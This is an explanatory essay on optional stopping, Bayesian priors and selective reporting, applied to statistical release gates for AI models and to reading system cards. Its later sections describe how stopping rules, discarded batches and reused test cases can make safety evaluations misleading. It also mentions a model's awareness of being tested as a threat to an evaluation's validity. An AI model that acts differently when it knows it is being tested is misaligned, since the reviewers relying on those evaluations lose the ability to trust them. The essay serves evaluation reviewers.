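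In *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), Mayo argues that ignoring the stopping rule allows a high or even maximal probability of error. She quotes the statistician David Cox, who thought the stopping-rule example alone was enough to refute the likelihood principle.

Bayesians can be misled too. *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) points out that if they start by treating every possible mean as equally likely, the probability they give to the true hypothesis matches the significance level, so they are certain to eventually give that hypothesis a low probability.

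Berger and Wolpert reply that the flat starting assumption causes the trouble. Someone who runs such a test presumably thinks that the mean might be exactly zero, and a Bayesian who suspects this should give zero some probability of its own. Suppose zero gets half of the probability, and the other half is spread over a bell curve centered on zero with ten times the variance of a single measurement. After Mayo's 169 measurements, the probability that the mean is exactly zero rises from 50% to 86%, so the result that looked like evidence against zero under the flat assumption is now evidence for it.

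This is a good reply, but knowing the stopping rule can change a sensible Bayesian's prior, even though the rule doesn't change the likelihood. A reader who doesn't know the rule can't make that adjustment.

When each hypothesis is a single, fixed failure rate, a tester who keeps sampling cannot guarantee a result that favours the false one. By Ville's inequality, the results have at most a 1/k chance of ever becoming k times as probable under the false hypothesis as under the true one. Mayo's example differs because the tester in effect compares a mean of zero with whichever mean best fits the data, and that mean shifts with the noise in each new measurement.

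Barnard made a similar distinction in 1962. He still thought the stopping rule was irrelevant when choosing among fully specified hypotheses, but relevant when testing a single hypothesis with no stated alternative. His example was someone who tests for extrasensory perception and continues until the result is significant at the one-in-ten-thousand level. Barnard would then look at how long that took, since success after a very long run is weak evidence.

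Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld worked out in 1996 when a Bayesian can be led to a foregone conclusion. With an ordinary prior, whose probabilities add up to 1, the average probability after a test equals the probability before it. If a developer thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, no stopping rule can guarantee a lower probability at the end. A flat prior over an infinite range doesn't add up to 1 in the ordinary way, so it can allow a foregone conclusion. A Bayesian with such a prior might even pay to avoid free evidence, contrary to Good's theorem.

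### Bayesian tests with convenient priors

Few testers have a prior they really believe. Most use a default from a textbook or software, and this practice reopened the dispute among psychologists.

Jeffrey Rouder argued in 2014 that Bayesians can stop collecting data whenever they like. He simulated many experiments, drawing the truth from the prior each time, and stopped each one according to its results. When the Bayesian calculation gave odds of ten to one for a hypothesis, that hypothesis was true about ten times as often as its rival.

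De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, varied and extended Rouder's experiment. They found that this protection can break down when the parameters of interest have default or pragmatic priors, as they do in most practical uses of these tests. Of the four types of default prior they distinguish, Type 0 causes no problems, while Types II and III cause quite severe ones.

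A version of the running example shows how a convenient prior can mislead. Suppose a tester compares an acceptable failure rate of 1% with a dangerous one but doesn't know how high the dangerous rate would be, so treats every rate from 5% to 100% as equally likely. Thirty clean trials are then more than 100 times as probable from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one. Averaged over the dangerous rates, the chance that a dangerous model ever produces a ratio this high is at most 1%. But a model that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 21% chance of passing all thirty trials. If the tester continues after a failure, 29% of such models reach the same ratio by trial 60.

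This doesn't show in the average because most of the imagined dangerous models fail so often that any test would catch them. A developer should expect the dangerous models that reach a gate to be the less obvious ones. It is safer to test against the 5% rate itself, as the e-process in the running example does.

Some default priors also depend on the plan. Berger and Wolpert mention that Harold Jeffreys's recommended priors differ between the two plans for the twelve trials. These priors give an estimated failure rate of 27% if the tester planned twelve trials and 24% if the tester planned to stop at the third failure. If the tester had no plan, Jeffreys's rule doesn't determine which prior to use.

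Jorge Tendeiro, Henk Kiers and Don van Ravenzwaaij later derived Rouder's results mathematically for the two tests he had simulated. This supports his claim about averages over the prior, which de Heide and Grünwald don't dispute. Their warning is more useful for a gate, where the guarantee has to hold for each dangerous model.

### This model, or this developer's procedure

Much of the disagreement disappears once readers specify what they want to know. For example, one developer might always run 229 trials, while another checks after every trial, up to 229, and releases the model at the first result that would pass a single-look test. For both developers, 10% of the models they test are dangerous.

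| | Single look at 229 | Stop at the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released (m) | 0.97% | 2.7% |
| Share of released models that are dangerous | 0.12% | 0.32% |
| Chance that a model with four failures in 229 trials is dangerous | 0.64% | 0.64% |

A customer who knows the full counts for one model can use the last row and ignore the stopping rule. A regulator deciding whether to trust the developer's tests in general needs the first row, which depends on the stopping rule.

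The second developer releases more dangerous models because it stops testing as soon as the evidence is barely sufficient. The first developer runs its tests to the end, so many of its models finish with only one or two failures in 229 trials, which is much stronger evidence. A reader who sees only the word "passed" would wrongly treat the two developers' models alike.

A reader who knows the counts but not the stopping rule can still use the likelihood ratio to limit the chance of a misleading result. Whatever the stopping rule, a dangerous model has at most a 1 in 17 chance, or 5.8%, of ever producing results that are 17 times as probable from an acceptable model. The developer could have claimed 0.97%, a sixth of that, by showing that it had planned 229 trials, so it has a good reason to publish its plan.

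The reader has to choose the acceptable rate of 1% without looking at the results. Choosing 1.7% instead, because it best fits four failures in 229 trials, raises the ratio from 17 to 29, but the limit then no longer applies, for the same reason as in Mayo's example.

### Results that never reach the report

Everyone in this dispute should object to selective reporting, because it changes the likelihood. Suppose a developer runs five batches of 60 trials and publishes only the best, which had no failures. The published result shows only that at least one of the five batches had no failures. That happens with 98% of acceptable models and 21% of dangerous ones, so the result is 4.7 times as probable from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one. If the developer had run only one batch and it had no failures, the ratio would be 12.

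If the developer would have kept running batches until one was clean, a report of only that clean batch is no evidence. Every model that sometimes passes a batch will eventually produce a clean one, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the developer publishes every batch, the evidence is intact, even though the stopping rule is the same.

Berger and Wolpert give an example in which an experimenter selects the analysis instead. The study had two treatment groups and a control group. The first treatment was not significantly better than the control at the 10% level, but it was significantly better at the 2% level once the experimenter pooled the control group with the second treatment group. The experimenter explained that nobody had expected the second treatment to work. To judge how plausible that is, a reader needs the results for all three groups, not just the pooled comparison.

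In their review of statistical practice, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) distinguish unplanned monitoring, which breaks the false-positive guarantee of a fixed-sample test, from selective reporting, which breaks both that guarantee and the stated coverage of confidence intervals. In their simulation with 100 looks at the data, an e-value procedure kept false positives to 2.2% of studies, but such a procedure solves only the monitoring problem. A developer who runs it on ten models and publishes the best result as though it were the only one still misleads the reader.

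### What to ask the developer

A reviewer can find out most of what matters with five questions:

- How many trials did the developer plan, and did it record the plan before the first one? With four failures in 229 trials, a recorded plan can bring the limit on m down from 5.8% to 0.97%.
- How often did anyone look at the results, and could a look have ended the test? A look that nobody could act on does no harm.
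- Which attempts, batches or candidate models did the developer discard, and why?
- Had the developer used any of the cases before, in training or in earlier tests? A good retest record would show both the reuse and the discards.
- Who could stop the test, and what else did they know? Someone who had seen incidents in internal use, or who had a launch date to meet, may have acted on information that is not in the counts.

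Complete counts matter more than the order of the questions. If the developer can't say why it stopped testing but can show that it reported every trial, the reviewer can use the likelihood ratio. If some trials may be missing, the reviewer can't recover them with a formula.

System cards contain some of this information, often in the list of corrections. In the most recent example, the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI's revision of 22 September added a note to the main text about the updated alignment evaluations, so a reader can see that there are two sets of tests. A reviewer should then ask whether OpenAI changed the tests because of the first results, since that would be a form of retesting. A week later OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. For these agents, a reviewer should ask which trials used the always-on set-up.

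Anthropic's cards include useful disclosures about reused cases. The November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects an earlier statement about which parts of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, Anthropic had used in training. The February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 reports that Anthropic reran eleven problems after removing leaked material, and the model still solved eight. Eleven problems are too few to tell whether the other three solutions had depended on the leak or the model was unlucky the second time.

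The Opus 5 card of July 2026 relies partly on a comparison with Fable 5, an earlier model that Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. A reviewer of Opus 5 therefore has to ask the same five questions about the tests of Fable 5.

Good answers would still not show whether the tests measure the right thing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review, found that several of the card's reassuring conclusions rested on comparisons or evaluations that its own findings put in doubt. The reviewer's concerns include the model's awareness of being tested and the use of very similar AI models as judges. The review argues that the card's reassurance goes further than the evidence in places, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.
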